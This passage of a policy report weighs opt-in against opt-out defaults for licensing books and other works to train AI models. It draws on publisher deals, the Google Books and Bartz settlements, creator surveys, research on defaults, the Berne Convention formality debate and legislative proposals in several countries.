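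The Authors Guild says that, to its knowledge, John Wiley and several other publishers neither sought authors' permission for their AI deals nor paid them. Wiley's first two deals brought in $23 million and $21 million. The claim about payment may be out of date. A Boston College Law Library guide says that every academic publisher to announce a deal has also said it intends to pay authors as their contracts provide.

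The only published opt-out rate for an AI training licence seems to come from music. AudioSparx, which licenses recordings for its members, agreed to let Stability AI train a music generator on them, and about 10% of members opted out when given the choice. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (Newton-Rex, 2024) cites the figure from press coverage of the deal. Newton-Rex is a composer who led Stability AI's audio team and resigned over the company's view that training on unlicensed work is fair use. He campaigns against opt-outs, but his only obvious reason to understate the figure is the use he makes of it.

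He takes the 10% as evidence that creators don't know they can refuse, but members of a licensing agency who were offered a paid deal may simply have liked the terms. His other example, the online course seller Udemy, is stronger evidence. Udemy gave its teachers a window to opt out of AI training, and many of them learned of it only after it had closed.

### What authors say they want

Surveys of creators show much more opposition than any of the opt-out counts.

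| Who answered | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand | 4,274 | 95% said AI companies must ask copyright holders before using their works as input, and 93% wanted payment |
| MIT Press book authors, late 2024 | over 850 of about 6,000 | Written comments, many calling training without consent exploitation |
| British government consultation on copyright and AI | 11,520 | 81% wanted a licence required in all cases, 3% an exception with an opt-out |

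The music figures come from Newton-Rex. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the MIT Press survey, and Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, reports on the consultation.

People and organisations answered the consultation because they cared about the issue, and creators' groups encouraged their members to respond, so the answers are not a random sample. About one author in seven replied to the MIT Press survey, and the rest may have been less concerned. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of the options for reform, shows how much the choice of respondents matters. In one survey it cites, from a musicians' society, 99% of creators said that AI companies had scraped their work without consent. In another, from a collecting society for visual artists, 22% said their work had been used for training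 and 63% weren't sure.

The wording of the question matters even more. Asking people whether AI companies need their permission is different from asking whether they would refuse it, and a songwriter can answer yes to the first and still sign a licence. Cambridge's authors seem to have done much the same. Plenty of academics object to unlicensed training, as the MIT Press comments show, yet a majority at Cambridge opted in when their publisher asked and offered a royalty. Newton-Rex compares the 95% with the 10% and concludes that opt-outs fail to register what creators want. Part of that gap must be silence from people who would have refused, but part of it comes from asking two different questions, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

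noyb's survey of Meta's German users was more direct, because it asked what they wanted done with their data. No survey of authors in any of these cases seems to have put an actual offer, with a price and a named company, to a random sample.

Owners with more staff also refuse more often. Newton-Rex quotes figures from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites. In mid-2024, 40% of its ten most-visited sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with 16% of the top hundred and 3% of the top million. Most small sites had made no choice about AI crawlers, but 85% of the customers who had made one blocked them.

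### What a default does by itself

Psychologists and economists have tested defaults by giving similar people the same choice with a different option already selected. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. In the group that had to opt in, 42% agreed. In the group that were donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors. A third group had to choose with nothing selected in advance, and 79% said yes. For organ donation, the opt-out result was closer to what people chose when there was no default.

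*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). By the usual conversion, if half of a group would take part under an opt-in, about 77% would take part under an opt-out. The effect varied widely: several studies found no significant difference, and two found an effect in the opposite direction. Defaults had larger effects when people saw the preselected option as a recommendation, or felt that they already had it and would be giving it up.

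An author might not take the default in an AI company's notice as well-meant advice. The same notice might carry more weight coming from the author's own publisher, and the Johns Hopkins addendum relies on this.

A larger difficulty in applying these results to copyright is that people in an experiment know they have a choice, because the researcher has just presented it to them. An heir who has never heard of the notice doesn't know there is a choice to make. The average effect can therefore understate the gap between the two rules, perhaps by a lot. In Lawenda's comparison of website platforms, the odds that a site refused AI training were at least 70 times as high on platforms that refused by default as on those where customers had to switch the refusal on. The average in the meta-analysis corresponds to a factor of about 3.4. Some of the difference between platforms has nothing to do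 with defaults, because they have different customers in different countries, but most of it probably comes from people who never opened the settings page.

Researchers do not appear to have randomly assigned authors to an opt-in or an opt-out for AI training. A publisher with a long backlist could easily do this by sending an opt-in letter to a random half of its authors and an opt-out letter to the rest, then phoning a sample of those who didn't reply to find out why.

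### What owners got in return

The terms on offer differ so much between these cases that the rates can't be compared without them.

| Arrangement | Default | What the owner received |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Publisher Program | Opt-in | Links to buy the book and a share of advertising revenue |
| Google's Library Project | Opt-out | A listing in search, with details of where to find the book |
| Google's rejected settlement | Opt-out | $60 to $300 for a book already scanned, then 63% of revenue |
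| HarperCollins | Opt-in | $5,000 for three years, half of it to the author |
| Cambridge University Press | Opt-in | 20% of net licensing revenue to the author |
| Johns Hopkins University Press | Opt-out | Under $100 to the author for each licence |
| Bartz settlement | Opt-out, with a claim form | About $3,100 for past copying, often half to the author |

The 2005 arrangement gave Google a searchable index and gave owners who did nothing a chance of finding readers. That chance was worth having for an out-of-print book that no shop stocked, and it cost the author nothing. This makes it more likely that some owners who did not opt out were content to be included.

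A trained model usually sends authors no readers, so the owner can gain only from a payment or from a separate service that looks up books and cites them. Denne told Authors Alliance that he expected such services to matter more to academic authors than training would. Cambridge requires attribution for any substantial extract, and its talks with some possible partners ended when they said they couldn't provide it. Cambridge also expects to pay differently for lookup and training. A lookup service can report which books it used, so royalties can be based on use, but money for training has to be divided across the whole list of titles.

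Those shares are small. Suppose a developer pays Cambridge $5 million, the hypothetical sum Authors Alliance put to Denne, for a licence covering 20,000 titles. Each title brings in $250, of which its author gets $50. The developer can typically train on the books for two to five years. It must then destroy the dataset but can keep the models, so an author who later regrets agreeing is in much the same position as one whose book was used without agreement.

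The publisher, by contrast, collects on every title at once. Pope described the returns for each Johns Hopkins author as modest and the total as "meaningful" for the press. Wiley's two deals were worth $44 million together. This may explain why publishers want to move quickly and why an individual author might not open the email, since $50 hardly justifies an hour spent on the contract. When the payment was $3,100 a title, owners filed claims for nine works in ten, even though half the money often went to the publisher.

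The Bartz payments are arriving in stages. Writer Beware reprints the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation of $3,127.28 per work, which subtracts the lawyers' fees and expenses from the fund and divides the rest by the number of works claimed. TAA's *Next Steps in Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2026), from an association of textbook and academic authors, puts the first instalment at about $2,204. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, that instalment was expected to go out in the week of 23 November 2026. The rest depends on Anthropic's last deposit of $450 million, due by September 2027. Even the smaller sum is seven times the most that Google's settlement would have paid for a scanned book. However, Google's settlement was also meant to let the books earn money in the future, whereas Anthropic was paying to avoid a trial over piracy.

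### Licences through a collecting society

When each title is worth $50, negotiating over each one isn't worthwhile. A collecting society can instead charge one standard fee for many owners' works, as with university photocopying. Such collective licences could also include smaller owners. According to the British government's assessment, most reported AI deals so far are between large rights holders and large developers.

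An ordinary collective licence is opt-in, since it covers only works whose owners have given the collecting society a mandate. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) announced in 2025 that it was developing such a licence for training generative AI, aimed at authors and publishers who can't negotiate their own deals. The CLA, which would sell the licences, had argued for permission and payment in the government's consultation, and it points out that 88% of online survey respondents wanted a licence in all cases. In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center added AI rights to its annual licences for companies in 2024, but only for internal use, so a drug firm's staff can run journal articles through an AI tool, but a developer can't use the licence to train a public chatbot on them.

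A second kind, the extended collective licence, also covers owners who never joined the society. The society signs for everyone whose work is of the same type, and owners who object can withdraw theirs. Nordic countries have used these licences since the 1960s, first for broadcasting. Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member states adopt them where getting permission from each owner would be so onerous that a deal is unlikely. The society has to be representative, treat members and non-members equally, publicise the licence, and let owners exclude their works easily at any time.

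Unlike Google's 2005 offer, this opt-out provides a fee for rightsholders who say nothing, and a body other than the user holds the money. Spain's culture ministry drafted a decree in November 2024 to allow such licences for training AI models. Artists' groups objected, and the ministry withdrew the draft about two months later. The fee evidently did not settle the complaint that nobody had asked the artists for permission.

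The society also has to decide what to do with money owed to owners it can't find. Under Google's settlement, the registry would have kept unclaimed revenue for five years and could then have spent part of it on looking for the owners. After ten years it could have given the remainder to literary charities. In the meantime, an independent fiduciary would have decided prices and other matters for unclaimed books. Several American states objected to the handling of the funds, but the judge never had to rule on their objections. For AI training, the sums for each book would be so small that a serious search might cost more than the book had earned.

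### 100,000 titles under each rule

The rates above give a rough estimate of what each default would provide to a developer who wants to train on 100,000 in-copyright books from many publishers. The estimate assumes that the share of orphan works equals the 8.3% of works in the Anthropic settlement that nobody claimed or withdrew, which makes 8,300 titles. It also assumes that the developer can find the owners of the other 91,700 and writes to all of them.

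| Rule, and where the rate comes from | Titles used | Titles whose owner gave an answer | Orphan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out, refusals as in the Anthropic settlement (0.4% of all titles) | 99,600 | 400 | 8,300 used |
| Opt-out, refusals as at AudioSparx (10% of owners reached) | 90,800 | 9,200 | 8,300 used |
| Opt-in, one in seven replies, as at MIT Press, and half of those agree | 6,500 | 13,000 | 8,300 left out |
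| Opt-in, half of all owners reached agree, a cautious reading of Cambridge's majority | 45,900 | at least 45,900 | 8,300 left out |
| Opt-in, agreement as high as the claims in the Anthropic settlement (91.3% of all titles) | 91,300 | 91,700 | 8,300 left out |

Under the opt-out, it hardly matters to the developer how well the scheme works. The second row has more than twenty times as many refusals as the first, yet the developer still keeps over 90,000 books. Under the opt-in, the number ranges from 6,500 to 91,300, depending on how hard the developer looks for owners and how much it pays them, so it has a strong incentive to do both well. The last row is an upper limit, because those owners were accepting about $3,100 a title for something that had already happened, and matching that for 91,300 titles would cost the developer about $285 million.

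The third column shows the number of books whose owners made a decision. In the first row, owners made decisions on 400 books, and another 91,300 had owners who could be reached but said nothing. The developer can't tell which of these owners were content, so their books aren't included.

Several of the inputs are shaky. AudioSparx's 10% is a share of members, not recordings. The one-in-seven reply rate comes from a request for opinions, and an offer of money would probably get more replies. "Orphans" is a loose label for the unclaimed works in the Anthropic settlement, because the administrator's letters were delivered for nearly all of them and many of the owners may just not have bothered to file a claim.

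For the kind of library Google scanned, though, 8.3% is probably far too low. If 40,000 of the 100,000 titles had no findable owner and the other owners refused at AudioSparx's rate, an opt-out would give the developer 94,000 books, including the 40,000 orphans. An opt-in would give it 30,000 if half of those other owners agreed. How many books count as orphans depends on who looks for the owners, as the Authors Guild showed with Michigan's list.

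## Choosing opt-in or opt-out as the rule

The default determines whether developers may use works whose owners never respond. A legislature choosing between opt-in and opt-out has to decide whether the developer or the owner should be responsible for finding the other, and who bears the loss when neither does.

### The case for opt-out

Defenders of opt-out start with the cost of finding owners. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2011), in *The Google Book Settlement and the Fair Use Counterfactual*, estimated what Google would have spent asking owners for permission. The partner libraries held about 10.5 million different books, and slightly less than a fifth were old enough to be out of copyright, which left about 8.4 million. At $200 a book to check its status, find the owners and negotiate, Google would have spent $1.68 billion before it paid any royalties. Sag (2009), in *Copyright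 and Copy-Reliant Technology*, had put the figure at between $1 billion and $10 billion.

Sag points out that the default would make no difference if asking and answering were free. If three in four authors want their books in the index, Google ends up with the same books whether 75% opt in or 25% opt out. The default matters once asking costs money. If each author who objects spends $20 worth of time doing so, the objections cost $42 million in total, a fortieth of what Google would have spent on asking every author.

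However, the people who bear the $42 million get nothing for it, and the figure leaves out authors who would have objected but never heard of the project. The larger sum also looks less prohibitive now that Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion over fewer than half a million pirated titles. The argument for opt-out is much stronger for the open web. Asking permission for the 5.85 billion image-text pairs in LAION's dataset would cost about $1.2 trillion at $200 each. Gibson (2010), a law professor commenting on the Google settlement, left open whether such costs would have stopped Google Books, but thought them clearly prohibitive for the internet, where people copy millions of works every day.

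A company can also get permission without asking each rights holder separately. In a filing in *The Authors Guild, Inc. et al v. Hathitrust et al*, the authors' side pointed out that rights holders in several other countries already licensed the mass digitisation of library books, in some cases through agreements with Google.

The second argument for opt-out, however, is that a collecting society can't sign up an owner nobody can find, unless the law lets it act for people who never joined. *Googling the Archives* (McCausland, 2009) describes how archives struggle when they must locate every owner before putting material online, and how the public loses access as a result. According to a commentary from Competition Policy International, "the genius of the settlement" was its answer to this problem. Google could not sign contracts with missing owners, so the settlement would have bound them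 until they came forward.

Orphan works, whose copyright owners can't be identified or found, are a better argument for opt-out indexing than for opt-out AI training. Someone who searches an index for a village may find a forgotten memoir and gain access to it. Training a model on the memoir may slightly improve the model's answers about the village, but it doesn't lead readers to the memoir.

Sag says that technologies which copy works in bulk need close to complete coverage to be useful. That is true of a search engine, because nobody can find a book that the index leaves out, but a language model can learn English without any particular novel. In *The Battle for Data* (2026), a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, Bartłomiej Biga warns that an opt-in would give too many people a veto. Economists call this the tragedy of the anticommons, and the standard example is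 a railway that has to buy every plot of land along its route. But a developer refused by one novelist can train on another novel, so a single veto does much less harm than it would to the railway.

Biga's point about small languages is harder to answer. He argues that restrictions make digitising local archives risky, and that countries which impose them give up the chance of models that understand their own culture. When a rightsholder refuses, a developer has far fewer substitutes for the text in Slovak than in English.

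In a brief from a six-month project that Meta paid for, Biga also estimates that an unrestricted exception for text and data mining would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035. An opt-out would preserve €942 billion of this, or 79%, so letting owners refuse would cost the other €258 billion. He measures all these gains against an opt-in, so the result depends on his assumption that an opt-in would slow AI development substantially. He also warns that an opt-in would drive developers to more permissive countries. If they moved but kept selling their models in Europe, Europeans would lose the work of building the models but could keep much of the benefit of using them. The €942 billion is therefore better read as an upper estimate from research paid for by an interested company than as the cost of asking permission.

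Biga adds that European companies have already built their operations around the opt-out in EU law, and that changing it would unsettle them. Britain and Australia have no comparable exception for commercial training, so the same argument favours keeping the opt-in there.

Opt-in also favours companies with money. At the $5,000 a title that HarperCollins negotiated, a licence for 100,000 books would cost $500 million. At the $250 in the Cambridge example, it would cost $25 million, which is still a lot for a university or a start-up. Companies that trained their models before the rule changed would have an advantage over newcomers that had to pay. A legislature can reduce these problems by exempting research, as the EU does, or by tying fees to revenue. An opt-out has compliance costs too, and Biga concedes that its frictions could exclude some developers permanently.

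Finally, people already deal with opt-outs elsewhere. In *Opting Out*, written while he was a law student, Mattioli (2007) compared Google's online form with book clubs that send the monthly choice unless the member declines it, and with the US Do Not Call Registry, which had received more than 100 million phone numbers. He found it "almost comic" that the Authors Guild attacked Google's opt-out in a class action, which is itself opt-out. He proposed that courts treat a fair opt-out procedure as an additional factor in deciding fair use.

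The Do Not Call registry is a better model than Google's form because one entry applies to all the telemarketers that the law covers, while a list sent to Google applied only to Google. Failing to register also does little harm, because a person can hang up on an unwanted call, but an author who missed a training deadline has no equivalent remedy.

### The case for opt-in

Copyright lets an owner refuse before anyone copies the work, so the person who wants to copy has to ask. The Authors Guild said in 2005 that Google's plan "turned longstanding precedents in copyright law upside down". *Standing Copyright Law on Its Head?* (2007), by the legal scholar Oren Bracha, treated the dispute as one about what kind of property copyright is.

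*A Thousand Times No*, a conference panel on opt-outs (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), recounts how the US Copyright Office came to side with copyright owners in May 2025. In 2023 the office asked the public whether AI training should be opt-in or opt-out, as part of a wider inquiry that drew more than 10,000 comments. Copyright owners wrote that an opt-out would be burdensome, useless once training was over, and ineffective for copies on sites they didn't control. AI companies answered that it might be the only workable way to develop the technology. The office concluded that an opt-out was inconsistent with the basic principle that using someone's intellectual property requires consent. It accepted that Congress could create an exception for training and that an opt-out would then preserve some of the owners' rights, but it doubted that opt-outs would be effective.

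The report was a pre-publication version, released the day after the White House dismissed the Librarian of Congress, who appoints the head of the office. Thomas Sullivan, a lawyer on the panel who represents rights holders, was not sure that the report still reflected the office's view or that the office's view mattered. The report's principle also covers only uses that need consent. On whether training does, Kochetkov notes that the report concluded that training is not automatically fair use and that each case needs its own analysis.

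Mattioli answers the argument from principle by pointing out that authors have often had to act to keep their rights. Under the US copyright act of 1790, an author had to register a book's title and then advertise the registration in a newspaper for four weeks. Until late in the twentieth century, an American publisher who left the copyright notice out of a book could lose the copyright. A 1976 congressional report praised the notice rule for putting material "that no one is interested in copyrighting" into the public domain. But Congress made these rules, so they are not evidence that a company can impose one, and the United States gave up most of them when it joined the Berne Convention in 1989.

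A more practical objection to opt-out is the burden on individual owners. Sandy Thatcher of Penn State University Press wrote on the mailing list Liblicense (2008) that many presses had been glad to join Google's Publisher Program but could not accept the "unconscionable burden" of researching the digital rights in all their past titles to opt out of library scanning. AI training multiplies the work because so many companies are involved. In Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025), Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times calls it "incredibly difficult" to keep track of even the very large ones. A website that lists hundreds of known crawlers had sent out free updates but was starting to charge for them.

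The British Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026) cites LAION's dataset of almost six billion images to argue that opting out every work and every copy of it is an insurmountable task for creators. The dataset's size is also an argument against opt-in, since no company could ask permission six billion times. But a photographer has to object only for her own pictures and their copies, while a company that asks permission has to deal with every photographer. The dataset's size is better evidence for collective licences than for either default.

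The alliance relies on Newton-Rex, who thinks better technology will not fix the problems with opt-outs. A register of fingerprints could deal with many of the copies that creators don't control, but no technology helps people who never learn that they could refuse.

Opt-in also gives the developer a reason to search for owners, since it can't use the books of those it fails to reach. Legal economists call this a penalty default, a rule set against the better-informed party so that it has to disclose what it knows. The developer is better informed than, say, a retired novelist because it knows what it plans to train on and when.

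An opt-in rule may not make developers search widely for rights holders. If each request costs $200, a company will write to five large publishers and ignore the author who self-published one memoir. Her book stays out of the model, as she would want if she objected to training, but the rule doesn't help her if she would have liked a $50 fee or a place in the training data.

Brookings also argues that AI should follow the logic of European privacy law, which it says makes companies ask before they collect personal data. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because Meta trained on its European users' posts under that same law without asking first.

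Sag's conditions are a good way to compare these arguments. He thought an opt-out would strengthen Google's fair-use case if most owners favoured inclusion or did not mind, if asking them would be very expensive, and if objecting was easy enough to protect the minority. He judged that Google could probably show all this for book search. For AI training, the evidence on owners' preferences is poor, and surveys of creators tend to suggest that most would object. Asking permission would be very expensive for web pages, but much less so for the backlist of a large publisher. Objecting is easy enough for someone who controls a website, but not for someone whose book other people have copied. An opt-out for training therefore seems easiest to defend for text on the open web whose author controls the site, and hardest for books.

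Sag also predicted that judges would make an opt-out a condition of fair use. In 2015 the Second Circuit ruled for Google without imposing that condition. If a legislature wants developers to honour objections in the United States, it will probably have to require this by law.

### Whether a duty to object breaks the Berne Convention

The Berne Convention, which binds nearly every country, may prevent a legislature from choosing opt-out. Article 5(2) provides that "the enjoyment and the exercise" of authors' rights "shall not be subject to any formality". Formalities are steps such as registering a book, depositing a copy or printing a notice. Scholars disagree about whether requiring authors to object counts as a formality.

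Jane Ginsburg (2016), in *Berne-Forbidden Formalities and Mass Digitization*, traces the ban on formalities to authors who lost their rights abroad. In the nineteenth century, an author who wanted protection in several countries might have to satisfy each one's formalities. The original 1886 convention required authors to comply only with those of their home country, but they found it hard to prove to foreign courts that they had done so. In 1908 the member states abolished formalities for foreign authors altogether. A country may still impose them on its own authors, and the United States requires owners of American works to register before they sue.

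Ginsburg reads "enjoyment" as covering the scope of an author's rights as well as their existence. A country cannot, for example, require authors to file a notice to control translations of their work. An opt-out exception is similar, because an author who files nothing loses control over one use of the work. Ginsburg concludes that requiring authors to opt out of such an exception breaks the convention.

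Ginsburg argues that the ban applies even where a country gives authors more than the convention's minimum. She therefore rejects the objection that a country is only being more generous when it adds an opt-out to an exception that would be lawful without one. This is the hardest part of her argument to accept, because it would mean that a country could take a right away completely but could not offer to return it on request.

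Scholars on the other side start from Article 10bis of the same convention, which lets countries allow the press to reprint articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless the publisher has expressly reserved the rights. Senftleben (2014), in *How to Overcome the Normal Exploitation Obstacle*, explains that the rule grew out of newspaper practice more than a century ago, when papers regarded reprinting as free advertising and small local papers could not have filled their pages without it. By 1967 the practice had changed and some proposed abolishing the rule, but several delegations successfully defended it. Senftleben concludes that an opt-out can be legitimate even where no such custom exists.

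Senftleben's main argument concerns the three-step test, which governs exceptions to copyright under the Berne Convention and later trade treaties. An exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. Paying the owner can help an exception pass the third step, but not the second. He argues that an opt-out helps with the second, because owners whose sales are at risk can protect them by objecting.

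He wrote this with search engines and fan videos in mind, before companies were buying licences to train on books. Publishers now earn money from those licences, so an exception for training could affect a normal way of exploiting a book. Whether it does depends on how well the opt-out works, because an author's objection does not fully protect licensing income if it fails to cover copies on other people's websites.

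Senftleben's reading of Article 5(2) follows the Dutch scholar Stef van Gompel, who distinguishes external conditions, which decide whether an author has rights or can enforce them, from internal conditions, which define how far the rights extend. On this reading, the convention bans only external conditions. Vyas and Badwal apply the distinction to AI training and argue that an opt-out regulates only the extent of an author's control. They point out that the sentence after the ban leaves "the extent of protection" to national law, and they cite a German delegate who said in 1884 that the ban concerned what an author must do for rights to come into being.

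One of Vyas and Badwal's own sources weakens their argument. In 1908 the German delegation listed examples of the external conditions that the convention would forbid, and the first was "the express prohibition of reproduction and the reservation of rights". An opt-out from AI training is a reservation of rights. Vyas and Badwal could answer that the delegation meant reservations on which all protection depended, and the remark does speak of steps that "secure protection". But it fits Ginsburg's reading at least as well as theirs. Article 10bis can also be read two ways, because the drafters may have expressly permitted a reservation requirement for news articles because the general rule would otherwise have forbidden it.

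The Berne Convention binds states, so under any reading it doesn't affect an opt-out that a company offers voluntarily, as Google did. It does matter for exceptions in legislation such as the EU's. There is serious doubt about whether opt-outs in such laws comply with Article 5(2), but it has not stopped anyone so far. World Trade Organization members have also agreed to comply with that article, but only a government can bring a complaint there, and governments that are considering opt-outs themselves have little reason to.

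Some reformers would rather change the treaty. Van Gompel's *Copyright Formalities in the Internet Age* (2013) discusses official reports that proposed making registration a condition for the full exercise of copyright, partly because poor ownership records create orphan works. A register of current owners would also make it cheaper for AI developers to seek permission.

### What lawmakers have proposed

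Judge Chin thought legislators should choose between opt-in and opt-out. In *Legislative Alternatives to the Google Book Settlement*, Samuelson (2011) reads Chin's 2011 ruling as finding that the settlement went too far in reordering copyright's default rules. Several governments have since considered the question for AI and reached very different answers.

| Place | Proposal | If the owner says nothing | Can the owner refuse? |
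|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Mining exception, law since 2019 | Company may train on text it can lawfully access | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Government proposal, December 2024, since dropped as the preferred option | Company may train | Yes |
| Australia | Government plan, 2026 | Company may train | Yes |
| India | Government committee's proposal, December 2025 | Company may train, and pays | No |
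| United States | Senate bill, July 2025 | Company may not train | Yes, by staying silent |

The British government proposed an exception like the EU's in December 2024 and presented it as a compromise between rights holders and AI companies. Adam Rendle, the London lawyer who led the conference panel, suggested that Brexit let Britain watch the EU struggle with opt-outs before copying them. The government accepted that workable opt-out technology had to exist before an exception came into force. Its consultation drew more responses than any other the UK Intellectual Property Office had run. The government's analysis found that 88% of online survey respondents wanted licences in all cases, and only 3% supported the government's preferred option. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. The Creators' Rights Alliance describes the proposal as "taken off the table".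 That probably overstates how final the retreat is, because the government has not adopted the licensing rule that most respondents wanted either.

Australia has moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025 its Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the idea of an exception for text and data mining. On 26 October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out and said that creators needed the right legal protections. A year later the government was planning an exception with an opt-out. Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026) reports that the government has announced legislation to let AI companies train on authors' work without a licence, and that it would cover authors from anywhere in the world. In a letter of 22 October 2026 signed by all 23 of its member organisations, the Creators' Rights Alliance writes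 only that the government is considering the idea.

British and American groups care about Australian law because whether copying is lawful depends on the law of the country where it happens. If a developer copies a British novel on a server in Sydney, Australian law applies. One permissive country could therefore weaken the protection authors have elsewhere, although a developer that sells its model in Europe would still have to respect rights reservations there.

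In December 2025, a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a rule that was neither opt-in nor opt-out. Developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access, and owners could not refuse, but developers would pay a royalty when they commercialised their models. A central body would collect the royalties and distribute them through collecting societies. The committee thought an opt-out would fail small creators, who might not know about it or be able to check whether companies obeyed it. Nasscom, the technology industry's trade body, dissented and asked for a copyright exception with an opt-out.

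Owners who never hear of the Indian plan lose nothing by not responding, provided that somebody can find and pay them. That is because the plan gives no owner the right to refuse, which many authors value more than the few dollars a title might earn. By Senftleben's account, the plan would also have trouble with the three-step test, because payment helps only at the third step. Since an Indian court has found training to be fair dealing, developers there might now ask why they should pay at all.

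Some members of the US Congress want an opt-in rule. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that use their copyrighted works or personal data to train AI without express prior consent. Because this right to sue would be separate from copyright, a developer might lose even if its training was fair use. An earlier Senate bill, the AI CONSENT Act of 2024, would have required opt-in consent for personal data only. The more modest TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records, but would not require the developer to get their permission first.

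Both sides of these debates cite Google Books. AI developers such as ROSS cite the 2015 ruling as authority for copying whole works without permission, while the publishers suing over Gemini cite its limits. Opponents of treating silence as consent can cite the 2011 ruling. Sag and Mattioli used Google's opt-out form to argue that objecting can be easy and fair, but they wrote before the courts ruled and before anyone trained chatbots on books. Lawmakers do not seem to have treated the August 2005 offer itself as a model.

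### Different defaults for different works

A legislature could apply an opt-in to books with findable owners and an opt-out to the rest. The rejected Google settlement used a rougher version of this rule, dividing books by whether they were in print. In the earlier example of 100,000 library books, 40,000 have no findable owner. If half of the other owners agree when asked, a pure opt-in gives the developer 30,000 books, while the mixed rule adds the 40,000 orphan works, for a total of 70,000. Searching for the owners of all 100,000 books would cost $20 million at Sag's price of $200 a book.

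The weak point of this rule is the search for owners, because a developer can gain books by searching badly. Suppose it finds the owners of only 40,000 books out of 100,000. If half of them agree, it can use those 20,000 books and the 60,000 whose owners it did not find. That makes 80,000, which is 10,000 more than a careful search would have given it. Michigan's librarians had no such motive and still put books by living authors on their list of orphans. Someone other than the developer should therefore do the searching, at the developer's expense, and publish the list of orphans well before training starts. Under the EU's directive on orphan works, an owner who turns up later can claim fair compensation. A rule for AI would need the same provision, because nobody can take the book back out of the model's weights.

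Senftleben finds that directive's requirement of a diligent search unattractive and perhaps unworkable. He instead suggests embargo periods, under which an exception applies only after a set time from publication, when most works have stopped earning money. With a 20-year period, for example, a developer would need the owner's permission to use a 2020 novel until 2040, and could use it after that unless the owner objected. A developer could see from the date on the title page which rule applies, without having to find the owner. The first Harry Potter novel, published in 1997, would have lost its opt-in protection in 2017, although it still sells and models have memorised more of it than of almost any other book. Its owners would certainly object in time, but a living author whose old books bring in a few hundred dollars a year might not.

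Extended collective licences, like the Nordic ones, combine a fee with an opt-out, and Ginsburg accepts these opt-outs under the Berne Convention. She reasons that the author keeps the full exclusive right and the law only presumes that a collecting society manages it. The convention mostly leaves the management of rights to states. In practice, though, an author who says nothing sees the same result as under a plain opt-out, apart from the fee. Axhamn (2019) notes that the EU's Court of Justice treated the French scheme for out-of-print books, which he finds somewhat similar to the Nordic licences, as a limitation on authors' rights. The EU's 2019 directive then gave extended licences their own legal basis.

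These licences also need strong societies. At a symposium recorded in *Collective Licensing for Digitizing Analog Materials* (2011), Dick Riddick of the Copyright Clearance Center asked whether anyone knew of a successful system in a country without well-organised author and publisher groups. This matters most in the United States, where no single society represents book authors as some Nordic ones do. Britain has such groups, and its author and publisher societies agreed to the opt-in AI training licence that the Copyright Licensing Agency is developing. Kochetkov thinks the licence would partly make up for the limits of individual opt-outs, since developers would owe payment through one body.

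A licence from one country's collecting society may not be valid in another. Ginsburg explains that this depends on whether the author's real or presumed grant to the society covered foreign rights, and on whether foreign courts recognise a grant the author never made. A Danish society could probably license a Danish developer to train in Denmark on Danish novels. A developer that trains one model on text in fifty languages would need many such licences, and a default rule for works those licences didn't cover.
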